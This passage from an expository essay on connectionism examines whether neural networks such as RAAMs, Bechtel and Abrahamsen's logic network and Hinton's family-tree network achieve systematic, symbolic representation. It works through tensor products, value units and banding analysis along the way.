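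The network did much worse on sentences that broke the grammar, such as "berries chase meat". It recovered only seven of 20, and six of those seven broke the grammar only in subtle ways. Blank and colleagues took this as a sign that the network had used regularities in its training sentences, and no doubt it had. But the result counts against the network as a model of systematic thought. Anyone who understands "rhino chase boy" and knows what berries and meat are can understand "berries chase meat" and see that it is absurd. A classical system could store the sentence as easily as any other.

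### Two ways of having parts

A packed sentence seems to have parts, since one can recover them, yet no portion of R₂ is the pattern for "John". In *Compositionality and the Explanation of Cognitive Processes*, the philosopher van Gelder (1989) distinguished two kinds of compositionality. In concatenative compositionality, the whole literally contains its parts, as the written expression "P&Q" contains a "P". In merely functional compositionality, reliable general procedures can build the whole from its parts and recover the parts from it, but the whole need not contain them.

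His example is Gödel numbering, a way of coding logical formulas as numbers. If the sign for "not" has the number 3 and the sentence P has the number 5, then "not P" has the number

2³ × 3⁵ = 1,944.

Every whole number has only one prime factorisation, so anyone can recover the 3 and the 5 from 1,944 by factorising it as 2³ × 3⁵ and reading off the exponents, even though neither digit appears in "1944".

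By this test, a RAAM is functionally compositional. Van Gelder thought Pollack had been somewhat misleading in calling his representations compositional "in the strictest sense". They lack classical constituents but still have structure, and Fodor and Pylyshyn had left such representations out of their argument. Sentences built in similar ways tend to get similar patterns, so an operation on the patterns could in principle treat similar sentences alike. Van Gelder admitted that connectionists had scarcely begun to devise such operations.

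Chalmers (1993), in *Connectionism and compositionality*, found a gap at the same point in Fodor and Pylyshyn's case against networks. Their argument also applies to a network that implements a Turing machine, a general-purpose symbol processor, although everyone agrees that such a network can handle structured meanings. Chalmers traced the error to the assumption that each concept has its own fixed set of units. That assumption fails for a Turing machine, where a symbol can occupy any square of the tape, and for a RAAM, where a word has no fixed pattern within the packed sentence because its effect on the pattern depends on its place in the tree.

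### Whether absent parts can have effects

Fodor and Brian McLaughlin made the most direct objection in a 1990 reply to Smolensky, which the philosopher Aydede examines at length in *Language of Thought*. They argued that only something present can cause anything, so if the pattern for a sentence does not contain the sentence's constituents, it would be "a miracle" for the pattern's effects to depend on them.

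Their target was Smolensky's tensor product, a method of combining patterns that is simple enough to check by hand. Each word and each role in the sentence has a pattern of numbers. The method puts a word in a role by multiplying every number in the word's pattern by every number in the role's pattern, then adds up the results for all the words to represent the sentence. Leaving the verb aside, suppose John is (1, 1), Mary is (1, −1), the role of lover is (1, 1) and the role of loved is (1, −1).

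| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| John as lover | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Mary as loved | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| John loves Mary (sum) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Mary loves John | 2 | 0 | 0 | −2 |

The network is only ever in the state (2, 0, 0, 2), which contains neither of the patterns that went into it, but the parts can still be recovered. Units 1 and 2 average 1, and so do units 3 and 4, which makes the lover (1, 1), or John.

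An operation can also respond to this structure without recovering the constituents. Reversing the signs of units 2 and 4 turns "John loves Mary" into "Mary loves John", and the same step swaps lover and loved for any two words, whatever their patterns. The constituents determined the four activities, and the operation acts on those activities, so no miracle is needed. Aydede could find no argument in Fodor and McLaughlin's paper beyond the remark about a miracle, and this example refutes that remark as a claim about what is possible.

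It does not answer Fodor and McLaughlin's wider demand that systematicity follow from the architecture as a matter of law. A designer chose the role patterns so that the swap would work, and could have chosen an operation that treats John and Mary differently. Hadley noted that if Fodor and McLaughlin were right that Smolensky's system fails this demand, it is doubtful that any other connectionist system of the time could meet it.

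### From active to passive

In *Syntactic Transformations on Distributed Representations* (1990), David Chalmers tested whether training can produce such an operation. He used five names and five verbs to make 125 active sentences, such as "John loves Michael", and paired each with its passive, such as "Michael is loved by John". He trained a RAAM to encode all 250 sentences, then trained a second network, with one hidden layer, to turn the packed pattern of an active sentence into the packed pattern of its passive.

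He used 75 of the pairs for training and the other 50 for testing, though Aydede gives the split as 70 and 55. For every test sentence, the RAAM's decoder unpacked the second network's output into the correct passive. A network trained to turn passives into actives also made no errors.

A classical program would take the active sentence apart, move the names and assemble the passive. The second network turned the packed pattern for the active sentence into the one for the passive in a single pass, without the words ever appearing separately. It cannot have looked up the answers, because the test pairs were not in its training data. So the packed patterns contained information about who did what to whom, and the network used it. This is much better evidence that a network uses such information than a cluster tree is.

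Aydede accepted that such a network might really respond to structure, but denied that it would then be an alternative to the classical view. He wrote that the arguments for classical symbols require representations with a combinatorial structure and processes causally sensitive to that structure, but do not require the whole to contain its parts. On his view, a fully successful RAAM would be a new and interesting kind of classical system. The dispute is therefore partly about definitions, because Fodor and McLaughlin had defined classical constituents as parts that are present in the whole. By that definition, a RAAM is not classical even if it does everything a classical system does.

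### Five names and five verbs

The experiment is a narrow test of systematicity. Five subjects, five verbs and five objects give 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 sentences, and the second network trained on 60% of them. On average, each name was the subject of 15 training sentences and the object of 15. The network had to handle the missing combinations, but it almost certainly never had to handle a name in a position where that name had not appeared in training, as people do when they first hear of someone new.

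The RAAM also had an advantage in the test that gave the perfect score, because it had trained on all 250 sentences. The test sentences were new only to the second network. When Chalmers trained the RAAM on a random sample instead, it generalised only partly to the rest. A later paper, *Distributed representations for extended syntactic transformation*, attributes this mainly to the codes he chose for the words, and reports that 100% generalisation is possible on his sentences. The weakness is therefore not inherent in RAAMs. But if success depends on how someone codes the words, the architecture alone does not explain it, and Fodor and Pylyshyn had asked for an explanation of why minds are systematic without exception.

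Chrisman (1991), in *Learning recursive distributed representations for holistic computation*, accepted Chalmers's demonstration but saw it as a drawback that the RAAM learns its patterns without regard to the inferences they must later support. This makes Chalmers's result more impressive as evidence, since nobody had shaped the packed patterns to suit the change from active to passive. But a different inference might need information that the patterns do not hold in usable form.

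Some of the networks that Blank and colleagues trained did well on compressed sentences. One learned to turn "X chase Y" into "Y flee X" from 16 pairs. It got all four test sentences right when the RAAM had been trained on them, and three of four when it had not. Its one error was to turn "junglebeast chase chimp" into "chimp flee cheetah". Another network, which had to detect whether a sentence mentioned an aggressive animal, was right on 85 of 100 sentences that neither it nor the RAAM had been trained on.

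A third network had to decide whether the subject and object of a sentence were the same, as in "bigfoot see bigfoot". It was always right when only the verb was new. But "tarzan" and "jane" had never appeared twice in one training sentence, and the network failed on every test sentence that repeated one of them, such as "jane see jane", answering "no" whatever the verb. It had apparently learned which repeated nouns to accept, rather than how to tell whether any two nouns were the same. Blank and colleagues suspected that the RAAM's patterns for the same word as subject and as object had too little in common, and thought a richer grammar might help.

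This failure matters more than its size suggests, because many logical inferences depend on comparing constituents. From "A or B" and "not A", we can infer B. Aydede points out that a system applying this rule must recognize that one sentence is a disjunction and the other a negation, and also that the negated sentence is one of the alternatives. Turning an active sentence into a passive requires no such comparison, so Chalmers's perfect score gives no reason to expect that his network could have learned to make one.

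## The logic network: bands that matched rules of inference

An argument such as "If A then B; A; therefore B" is valid only because the second premise repeats the letter after "if" and the conclusion repeats the letter after "then". To judge such arguments, a network has to compare parts of its input, which the network that failed on "jane see jane" had not learned to do. Bechtel and Abrahamsen first used a set of 576 arguments of this kind in 1991 and describe it in *Connectionism and the Mind* (2002). Other researchers later trained a network on the same set and found that its hidden units had bands, narrow ranges of activity separated by gaps. Some of these bands together nearly matched a textbook rule of inference.

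### The 576 arguments

Bechtel taught logic, and he and Abrahamsen noticed that students were slow to learn even simple argument forms and often confused valid forms with similar invalid ones. Some students wrote out a template for each form and compared every problem with the templates. Bechtel and Abrahamsen suspected that the students were learning to recognise patterns, which networks do well, rather than acquiring mental rules.

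Their arguments have 12 forms:

| First premise | Name | Valid | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|
| if p then q | modus ponens | p, so q | q, so p |
| if p then q | modus tollens | not q, so not p | not p, so not q |
| p or q | alternative syllogism | not p, so q | not p, so not q |
| p or q | alternative syllogism | not q, so p | not q, so not p |
| not both p and q | disjunctive syllogism | p, so not q | not p, so q |
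| not both p and q | disjunctive syllogism | q, so not p | not q, so p |

Two different letters from A, B, C and D replace p and q, which allows 12 choices, and each letter can be negated or not, which allows four combinations. This gives 12 × 12 × 4 = 576 arguments. Two negations cancel, so if q is "not C", then "not q" is simply "C".

The network has 14 input units. Two units code each letter, one codes whether it is negated, and two code the connective ("if…then", "or" or "not both"). "If A, then not C; not C; therefore A" becomes 0 01 11 1 11 for the first premise, 1 11 for the second and 0 01 for the conclusion. Two output units code the argument's form, and a third codes whether it is valid.

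Bechtel and Abrahamsen's network had two layers of ten logistic hidden units. After training on a third of the arguments, it got roughly three-quarters of a second third right. After training on both thirds, it got 84% of the final third right, where guessing would give 12.5%. They did not analyse its hidden units.

Berkeley, Michael Dawson and colleagues (1995) did analyse their network, in *Density Plots of Hidden Value Unit Activations Reveal Interpretable Bands*. It had a single layer of ten hidden units and used a different activation function, and they trained it on all 576 arguments.

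### Value units

A logistic unit becomes steadily more active as its summed input rises. Berkeley (1997), in *What Is Connectionism?*, describes an alternative called a value unit, which is most active at one particular sum and less active on either side of it. Its activation function is a bell-shaped (Gaussian) curve,

a = e^(−π(s − μ)²),

where s is the weighted sum, μ is the centre of the curve and a is the activity. At the centre the activity is 1. It falls to 0.46 when the sum is 0.5 away from the centre, and to 0.04 when the sum is 1 away.

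Suppose a value unit has its centre at 0 and receives three binary inputs through weights of 1, −1 and 0.1:

| Inputs | Sum | Activity |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0.1 | 0.97 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0.1 | 0.97 |
| 0, 1, 1 | −0.9 | 0.08 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 0.04 |
| 0, 1, 0 | −1 | 0.04 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1.1 | 0.02 |

The activities for the eight inputs fall into two bands, one from 0.97 to 1.00 and the other from 0.02 to 0.08. Binary inputs allow only a limited number of sums. The curve is also nearly flat at its peak and far out on either side, so slightly different sums there give almost the same activity. On the steep parts of the curve, small differences between sums change the activity more. For example, sums of 0.3 and 0.5 give activities of 0.75 and 0.46.

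In this example, the upper band contains exactly the inputs whose first two bits are equal. A single value unit can therefore detect whether two bits match (the negation of exclusive-or), whereas a network of threshold units needs a hidden unit to do this. This ability is useful in a task that depends on matching letters, and it helps explain why one hidden layer was enough.

### From bands to features

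Berkeley sets out the analysis in five steps:

1. Train a network of value units on the task.
2. Freeze the weights, present every training input again and record the activity of each hidden unit.
3. For each hidden unit, plot one dot per input on a scale from 0 to 1, and shift the dots up or down at random so that they do not cover one another. The result is called a jittered density plot.
4. Look for bands in the plot.
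5. Find the "definite features" of each band.

A definite feature is a property that every input in a band shares. It is unary if a single bit has the same value throughout the band, and binary if two bits are always equal or always opposite. In a manual for software that carries out the analysis, Gunay (2000) explains how to find these features from two statistics. A bit is constant if its average over the band is exactly 0 or 1. Two bits always match if their correlation is exactly 1, and always differ if it is exactly −1. In the example above, neither band has a unary feature, but each has a binary one.

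Very small bands can have definite features by chance. Five random 14-bit inputs would share about five binary features on average, but 12 would rarely share any.

### A tidy unit and an untidy one

Hidden unit 8 of the logic network had three clearly separate bands, each with 192 arguments:

| Band | Mean activity | Connective bits | Connective |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.03 | 01 | or |
| B | 0.11 | 11 | if…then |
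| C | 0.82 | 10 | not both |

Berkeley calls this unit a connective detector. The match is perfect, but it is not much of a discovery, because the connective was already in both the inputs and the targets. Two input bits encode it, and the network has to identify the form of each argument, which for "or" and "not both" depends only on the connective. The vowels in NETtalk are a similar case. In *Connectionism Reconsidered*, Berkeley accepts that one can know in advance that a successful network must respond to the connective.

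It is also unclear whether the rest of the network responds differently to band A and band B. An output unit receives unit 8's activity multiplied by the weight between them. If that weight is 1, the gap between 0.03 and 0.11 changes the output unit's sum by 0.08, which would lower an activity of 1 only to 0.98. If the weight is 10, the sum changes by 0.8 and the activity falls to 0.13. The gap could therefore affect the output much only if the weight is large, and Berkeley's article does not report the weights. The output would not have to rely on unit 8 either, since eight of the ten hidden units were sensitive to the connective, according to Bechtel and Abrahamsen.

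A researcher could settle this by holding unit 8 at 0.03 for every "if…then" argument and checking whether any answers changed. If none did, the unit would be detecting only "not both", despite its three bands.

Unit 8 was unusually tidy, and Berkeley contrasts it with unit 3:

| Band | Arguments | Median activity | Definite features |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 456 | 0.00 | none |
| B | 12 | 0.81 | the connective is "or"; the first premise's first letter is negated and recurs in the conclusion; its second letter recurs in the second premise; the second premise and conclusion are not negated |
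| C | 86 | 0.99 | the first premise's first letter recurs in the conclusion; its second letter recurs in the second premise |

These counts add up to 554, so 22 arguments are missing. The mistake is probably in band C. Each combination of form and signs comes with 12 choices of letters, so a band that does not depend on particular letters must contain a multiple of 12 arguments. The other counts, 456 and 12, are multiples of 12, but band C's 86 is not. Adding the missing 22 gives 108, which is a multiple of 12.

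The definite features of band B fit exactly 12 arguments in the set, all invalid and of the form "Not A or not B; B; therefore A". The unit is in this band only when an argument has all of these features, and always when it does.

The features of band C do not fully determine which arguments fall in it. In half of the 12 forms, the second premise is about q and the conclusion is about p, so 288 arguments have both features. Bands B and C together contain at most 120 of them, even counting the missing 22, so at least 168 arguments have the features of band C but barely activate the unit. Whatever else determines membership in band C cannot be a constant bit or a matching pair of bits, because the analysis would have found it. Definite features describe what the members of a band have in common, but they may fall well short of explaining why those members are in it.

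### The network's version of modus ponens

All the valid modus ponens arguments, 48 in total, put the ten hidden units into the same ten bands. Unit 8, for instance, was always in its "if…then" band, and unit 3 was always in band A. Berkeley collected the definite features of the ten bands and compared them with the textbook rule:

| Condition | Textbook rule | Network |
|---|---|---|
| The connective is "if…then" | yes | yes |
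| The letter after "if" is the letter in the second premise | yes | yes |
| Those two letters have the same sign | yes | yes |
| The letter after "then" is the letter in the conclusion | yes | yes |
| Those two letters have the same sign | yes | no |

The match is striking because nobody had given the network any rules. But because of the missing condition, the network's version accepts "If A then B; A; therefore not B", an invalid argument whose conclusion is the opposite of the correct one.

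Berkeley attributes the omission to the restricted training set. With "If A then B" as the first premise and A in the second, there are four possible combinations of signs, but only two of them occur in the set:

| Second premise | Conclusion | In the training set |
|---|---|---|
| A | B | yes, as valid modus ponens |
| A | not B | no |
| not A | B | no |
| not A | not B | yes, as invalid modus tollens |

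Once the second premise is known, the sign of the conclusion adds nothing, so training had no reason to make the network check it.

The same reasoning casts doubt on a condition that the network seems to share with the textbook. In all 576 arguments, the second premise contains one of the first premise's two letters and the conclusion contains the other. If every argument in a band repeats the letter after "if" in its second premise, every conclusion in that band must contain the letter after "then". Banding analysis would list this feature even if the letter in the conclusion had no effect on the hidden units.

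A network could judge every "if…then" and "not both" argument in the set, 384 of the 576, without using the conclusion. It needs the conclusion only for arguments with "or", because "A or B; not A" occurs both with "therefore B" and with "therefore not B". So the network might also accept "If A then B; A; therefore D". The 14 input units can represent this argument, so it would be easy to test, but Berkeley's article reports no tests on arguments outside the set.

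In *Connectionism Reconsidered*, Berkeley writes that the traditional rules of inference may be the only way to determine validity. If so, any system that judges arguments correctly would have to use them, and we could learn something about people from finding them in a network. But this network judged all its arguments correctly with a condition missing, so the traditional rules are not the only way to judge this set correctly. A broader set, containing all four combinations of signs, would test his suggestion better.

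### More than an implementation?

Fodor and Pylyshyn had argued that a network with the right structure would merely implement a classical theory. Dawson, Medler and Berkeley replied to this kind of objection in *PDP networks can provide models that are not mere implementations of classical theories* (1997; PDP, or parallel distributed processing, is another name for connectionism). They concluded that a network can look very classical inside, but interpreting it can still produce a cognitive theory that is not a mere implementation.

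The match with modus ponens supports their point about appearance, at least as far as the conditions go. Rules that are not in the textbooks are better evidence for a new theory. Bechtel and Abrahamsen report one, a default rule that classifies any argument with "or" as a valid alternative syllogism unless something else about it stands out. The features that stand out seem to be signs that the argument is invalid. Band B of unit 3, which contains only invalid arguments with "or", could be one of those signs.

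A network trained to tell edible mushrooms from inedible ones relied even more heavily on a default. In *Of Mushrooms and Machine Learning*, Dawson and Medler (1996) trained this network, which had four hidden value units, on 8,124 descriptions. Of the 4,208 edible mushrooms, 4,064 produced almost no activity in any hidden unit, and the network classified them as edible because it had detected nothing poisonous. The other 144 fell into the same bands of one hidden unit as poisonous mushrooms. The network identified them by combining that unit's activity with that of another unit, which responded to signs of edibility such as a smell of almonds.

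Default rules make different predictions from textbook logic. The argument "A or B; A; therefore B", which does not occur in the training set, is invalid in textbook logic, but the default rule would accept it unless some hidden unit happened to respond to it. In this sense the network does not merely implement the classical theory of inference.

A defender of the classical view could reply that the default rule is itself symbolic, and that an ordinary program could use it to make the same judgements. If so, the network helped researchers discover a new classical theory but is only one way to run it. That would be a useful contribution to psychology, though smaller than many connectionists hoped for.

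The reply credits the network with too much, however, if "classical" means what Fodor and Pylyshyn meant. Their rule for inferring A from "A&B" works on expressions of any length and produces the conclusion. The logic network accepts only four letters and can only evaluate a conclusion it is given. Its ten bands are the same for all 48 valid modus ponens arguments, so they contain no constituent for A or B from which to build a conclusion.

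Bechtel built another network that did produce conclusions. Given a proof's premises, goal and completed steps, it had to supply the next step. It got 82% of the steps right in new proofs that followed the 14 patterns it had trained on, and 79% in proofs that followed six new patterns. Bechtel and Abrahamsen compare it to a person working on paper, who needs only to recognise what to do next. In their view, the mind can follow the rules of logic by using symbols on the page, without manipulating symbols internally. This is a more radical answer to Fodor and Pylyshyn than finding rules in the hidden units, though Bechtel's network had an easier task than a person who has to reason without paper.

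### Whether implementation matters

In *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, Chater and Oaksford (1990) accept that connectionism is a theory of implementation but deny that this makes it irrelevant to psychology. It would be irrelevant only if the cognitive level were autonomous, meaning that one could specify its rules completely without mentioning the hardware. Chater and Oaksford doubt that minds are autonomous in the way programs are.

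One of their arguments is about speed. A program could add two numbers by taking 1 from the second and adding it to the first until the second reaches zero. Adding a million to a million this way takes a million steps. People do the sum in less than a second, and connectionists had estimated that the brain has time for only about 100 successive steps in a second. Chater and Oaksford allow that the true limit could be ten or a hundred times higher, but even then this method is far too slow. So the brain's hardware helps determine which theories of thinking are plausible.

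Chater and Oaksford's most ambitious argument is about everyday inference. If Fred walks past the window at nine every morning to buy a newspaper, a neighbour who sees him will infer that he is about to buy one. But the inference fails on Christmas Day, or if Fred is being mugged, or if he is already reading *The Times*. A classical rule would have to list every exception, and they think the list is endless. A network with distributed representations has defaults without anyone writing them down, as when it extends what it learns about chimpanzees to gorillas. They call the chimpanzee case a toy example, and it does not show that a network could handle the inference about Fred.

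The logic network gives little support to this view of implementation, mainly because the banding analysis is so neat. If the network's answers depend only on which bands its hidden units are in, then a list of bands and rules predicts every answer, and the hardware adds nothing to the prediction. The network would then be autonomous in the sense that Chater and Oaksford reject for minds. If its answers also depend on differences within bands, the hardware matters, but the rules are only approximate, much as Smolensky expected. One could test this by replacing each hidden unit's activity with the average for its band, as one could do with clusters, and seeing whether the answers change.

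Bechtel and Abrahamsen favour the view that the rules are approximate. They argue that the network's encodings are less brittle than rules, and that bands nobody could interpret may have helped it in ways too subtle for a few simple rules to capture. They give no measurements to support this. They also point out, with better support, that the network's representations are distributed, so no single part of it is the rule for modus ponens.

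### Bands and the shape of the curve

Bechtel and Abrahamsen also object that the Gaussian activation function produced the bands. Dawson and Medler report that the 1995 study did not find such bands typical of logistic networks. If the bands come from the activation function rather than from learning, they provide little information about networks in general.

Hidden unit 7 shows how much the curve contributes. According to Bechtel and Abrahamsen, its activity was about 0.99 for "not both" arguments whose second letter was positive, 0.06 for those whose second letter was negated, and 0.54 for all arguments with "if…then" or "or". (They write "and/or" between the conditions on "not both" and the sign, but only "and" keeps the bands separate.)

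The input unit for the letter's sign adds the same amount to the sum whatever the connective is. It must therefore change the sum for "if…then" arguments as well, although the activity stays the same. The bell curve makes this possible, because sums at equal distances on either side of its centre give equal activities. Working backwards from the reported activities gives these distances:

| Connective | Second letter | Sum minus centre | Activity |
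|---|---|---|---|
| not both | positive | 0.06 | 0.99 |
| not both | negated | 0.95 | 0.06 |
| if…then, or | positive | −0.44 | 0.54 |
| if…then, or | negated | 0.44 | 0.54 |

Negation adds about 0.89 to the sum in both cases, or subtracts it if all the signs are reversed. The band at 0.54 therefore comes from two separate groups of sums, which the curve maps to the same activity. Gunay notes in *Observing Hidden Unit Activations* that one can plot a hidden unit's summed input as well as its activity. A plot of the sums for unit 7 should show two groups where the plot of its activities shows one.

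The curve therefore helped to make this band, but training also had to place the two groups at equal distances from the centre and keep ten or so other input bits from spreading them out. The band is also real in its effect on the output units, because they receive only unit 7's activity, which does not indicate which side of the curve it came from. Berkeley then argued that such activities count as symbols on a broad definition, a conclusion that *Coarse Coding in Value Unit Networks* calls premature.

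The output units of the logic network are also value units, which makes a middle band more useful. An output unit with its centre at 2.16 and a weight of 4 from unit 7 would come on when unit 7's activity is 0.54 and stay off when it is 0.06 or 0.99. A logistic output unit cannot do this with unit 7 alone, because its activity either rises or falls steadily as unit 7 becomes more active. Middle bands are therefore less useful in logistic networks, and one would expect any bands there to lie mostly near 0 and 1.

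Berkeley and Gunay later extended banding analysis to networks of sigmoid (S-shaped) units, which include logistic units. The method therefore does not depend on the bell curve, but a band in a sigmoid unit can represent less. Suppose a logistic unit receives two bits through weights of 5 and −5. Its activity is 0.50 when the bits are equal, 0.99 when only the first is on and 0.01 when only the second is on. The band for equal bits lies between the bands for the two kinds of unequal bits, so the network needs at least one more hidden unit for a logistic output to distinguish equal bits from unequal ones.

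## The kinship network: are bands symbols?

One hidden unit in the logic network had a separate band for each connective. In a paper he presented in 1997 and published in 2000, Berkeley argued that such bands make a prima facie case that networks are symbolic systems. By Smolensky's definition, the activity of a single unit is a subsymbol. Berkeley reasoned that if that activity also denotes something, such as "or", then it is a symbol too on a broad definition, and the difference between symbols and subsymbols may be smaller than people had supposed.

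The psychologists Darren Piercey and Michael Dawson replied in *Coarse Coding in Value Unit Networks* (1999). Dawson had helped analyse the logic network, but he and Piercey based their argument on a different network, which answers questions about family relationships.

### Two definitions of a symbol

Berkeley took the broad definition from Vera and Simon (1993). *Situated Action* calls patterns symbols "when they can designate or denote". Herbert Simon helped found the view that intelligence depends on processing symbols, and the article defends that view against researchers who thought that much everyday action needs no symbols. Vera and Simon apply their definition generously, counting a robot that passes sonar readings between its layers of control as an orthodox symbol system. They also find symbols in DNA, and write that the activation of a neuron can be a symbol as readily as a tiny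 magnetic field can. In a footnote, they say they believe a neural network for driving is symbolic, but they do not argue for it.

The driving network, ALVINN, steered a robot vehicle from camera images after training on how people drove it. In *Reconstructing physical symbol systems*, Touretzky and Pomerleau (1994) complained that Vera and Simon were trying to force ALVINN into "their already bulging symbolist tent". They thought symbols must also combine into larger representations, and that ALVINN's hidden units, which they described as tuned filters, do not. They also objected to such a broad definition of symbols because, if symbols and signals are the same thing, nobody could deny that symbols are sufficient for intelligence except "a dualist or some other sort of mystic" (quoted in Wikipedia's *Physical symbol system*).

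Touretzky (1993), in *The Hearts of Symbols*, had said much the same about a network that learned spatial words such as "above". It contained detectors but no symbols, because symbols compose into "systematic, combinatorial representations". He thought a symbol in a trained network could be a cluster of points that varied with context, as Elman's word patterns did, and need not look like a mark on a Turing machine's tape. So the strict definition allows for symbols in networks, but whether a cluster or band qualifies depends on what it can do as well as what it stands for. By that standard, the connective detector in the logic network, like a detector for "above", is not a symbol.

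Berkeley accepted that the activities of hidden units fail the strict definition, but he declined to choose between the strict and broad definitions, so his conclusion depends on the broad one. Under that definition, he hardly needed the logic network to reach it, because Smolensky's own example of a subsymbol, a unit for a feature of speech sounds, already denotes something. Banding analysis is useful for finding out what a unit denotes when nobody has assigned it a meaning, but nobody doubted that a subsymbol could have one.

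Having symbols is also not enough to make a network a symbol system. Vera and Simon define a symbol system as having a memory for symbols and processes that build them into structures and modify those structures. The logic network retains nothing from one argument to the next and builds no structures. Given what they say about ALVINN, Vera and Simon would probably have counted it as a symbol system anyway, but their stated definition supports Berkeley less than the sentence he quotes from it.

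### Hinton's family trees

The family problem comes from a network that Hinton described in 1986. It had to learn about two families, one English and one Italian, whose trees had the same shape and 12 people each. In the English family, Christopher and Penelope are the parents of Arthur and Victoria, and Andrew and Christine are the parents of James and Jennifer. Victoria marries James, and their children are Colin and Charlotte. Arthur's wife is Margaret, and Jennifer's husband is Charles. Given a person and a relationship, the network had to name the relative. For "James" and "father", the correct answer was "Andrew".

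Each person had one input unit and one output unit, so the codes contained no information about a person's family or generation. The input units for people fed a group of six hidden units, and a later layer combined the activity of these six units with information about the relationship. Hinton trained the network on 100 of the 104 possible questions.

He then looked at the weights from each person to the six hidden units. One unit mainly separated the English from the Italians. Another encoded a person's generation, and another the branch of the family. As with Elman's word classes, these features came from the part each item played in the training examples. Most of the units ignored nationality, so the network could use the same features for both families, and what it learned about fathers in one tree could help with fathers in the other.

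### Six families and six hidden units

*Coarse Coding in Value Unit Networks* describes a version with six families of the same shape. There are 52 questions about each family, so 312 in all. The network has 21 input units, six hidden units and nine output units, and the hidden and output units are all value units. Twelve of the inputs stand for the 12 relationships. The other nine code the person:

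- three bits for the family;
- one bit for gender;
- two bits for the generation;
- three bits to distinguish people of the same gender and generation.

The network gives its answer in the same nine-bit code. Colin has two uncles, so to answer "Who is Colin's uncle?" the network has to turn on two of the last three bits. Training stopped after 2,734 passes, when every output that should have been 1 was at least 0.9 and every output that should have been 0 was at most 0.1.

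Piercey and Dawson's code gives the network each person's family and generation, which Hinton's network had to learn. Hidden units that respond to family are therefore no more surprising than a connective detector. Piercey and Dawson also trained the network on all 312 questions, so they had none left to test whether it could answer new ones.

All six hidden units had clear bands. Units 0 and 4 responded only to the family. The bands of the other four had definite features that concerned positions in the tree and applied to every family.

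Piercey and Dawson work through the question "Who is the father of the second female of generation two?" In the English tree this is "Who is Victoria's father?", and the answer is Christopher. Leaving out the two family units, the question produces these bands:

| Hidden unit | Band | Questions in band | What the questions ask for | Possible answers in one family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 156 | not an aunt or uncle | anyone |
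| 2 | B | 12 | Victoria's mother or father | Christopher, Penelope |
| 3 | D | 36 | Andrew's wife, Christine's husband, or a parent of Victoria or James | Christopher, Penelope, Andrew, Christine |
| 5 | A | 156 | a male relative | the six men |

No single band in the table identifies Christopher, but he is the only person who fits all four. This is coarse coding, in which the overlap between several broadly tuned units identifies one item. Neuroscientists use the same idea to explain how people can see differences in position smaller than any single receptor could detect.

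If the question is about Victoria's mother instead, only unit 5 changes bands. It moves to band H, and Penelope is now the only person who fits all four bands.

The example is somewhat less impressive than it looks. The paper describes bands that pick out 156 different individuals, but six families of 12 contain only 72 people, so these must be counts of questions. The bands of units 2 and 5 are also enough to identify Christopher without the other two, because he is the only man who is a parent of Victoria. (The paper's table also appears to list this question under another band of unit 1, though that band is too small for all the questions listed there. The answer is the same either way.) A few bands do single out one position. The smallest band of unit 3 contains just one question from each family, the one about Victoria's brother, and only Arthur fits it.

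Still, most bands cover several positions in the tree, and many need an "or" in their descriptions, as the one for unit 3 does. Someone writing a program about families would not create a symbol for "Andrew's wife, Christine's husband, or a parent of Victoria or James". Piercey and Dawson report that such bands are typical of value unit networks, and that bands as easy to name as those for the connectives are rare.

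### Why a clear label is not enough

The two family units look like an exception. Each of unit 0's six bands contains the questions about exactly one family, so a researcher can identify the family from unit 0's activity alone. Unit 4 has one band each for families 1, 5 and 6, and groups families 2, 3 and 4 together.

Piercey and Dawson say that the output units need both unit 0 and unit 4. If someone removed unit 0 and tested the network on family 5, unit 4 would still be in its "family 5" band, but in their view the network would not produce the correct family code. They do not report carrying out this ablation.

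Their table of bands supports their claim. If the band letters run from lowest to highest activity, as they do in the logic network, the order of the families along unit 0 is 3, 1, 2, 5, 6, 4. Their codes are 011, 001, 010, 101, 110 and 100, so the middle bit alternates between 1 and 0 as the activity of unit 0 rises. A value unit turns on in only one range of its summed input, so an output unit connected only to unit 0 could not follow this alternation, whatever the weight.

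It can do so with help from unit 4. The activities in this example are invented, but they keep the order of the bands in both units. The output unit for the middle bit is centred at 0.1. It receives unit 0's activity through a weight of 2 and unit 4's through a weight of −2.

| Family | Middle bit | Unit 0 | Unit 4 | Sum | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.0 | 0.97 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.45 | −0.8 | 0.08 |
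| 2 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.2 | 0.97 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.60 | 1.00 | −0.8 | 0.08 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.1 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 2.0 | 0.00 |

Without unit 0, the sum for family 6 would be −1.7 and the output would fall to almost zero, even though unit 4 would still show the activity that it shows only for family 6. The label "family 6" correctly describes when that activity occurs. But the output unit responds to a sum, so it can be on or off for the same activity in unit 4, depending on what unit 0 adds.

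### Content and processing

Piercey and Dawson concluded that Berkeley had looked at what the bands stand for and ignored how the network uses them. Smolensky had defined subsymbols by both their fine-grained meanings and their part in numerical computation. A band that denotes "or" might narrow the difference in meaning between subsymbols and symbols, but the difference in use remains, because the output units still add up weighted activities instead of joining symbols together or taking expressions apart.

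In 2001 Dawson and Piercey developed the argument further, using two networks, one of them the logic network. They now distinguished the content that a band has for the researcher from the content it has for the output units, and argued that the two can be quite different. Part of their evidence came from removing pieces of the logic network (lesioning) and examining its answers. Berkeley later repeated the lesions and traced the effects to the threshold function that Dawson and Piercey had applied. When Berkeley used a threshold function much closer to the one in the original studies, the significant effects disappeared.

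That reply weakens the evidence from the logic network but not the reasoning about families. The alternating middle bit shows that a researcher can learn everything about the family from a hidden unit, even though a single output unit cannot use it that way. The connective detector's closely spaced bands for "or" and "if…then" raised a milder version of the problem.

Piercey and Dawson also accuse Vera and Simon of ignoring processing, but the charge is less fair to them. Vera and Simon's definition requires that a system can compare two patterns and behave differently depending on whether they match, and much of their article is about processes. They do not, however, require the processes to be of a special kind.

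### Is finding the overlap a symbolic operation?

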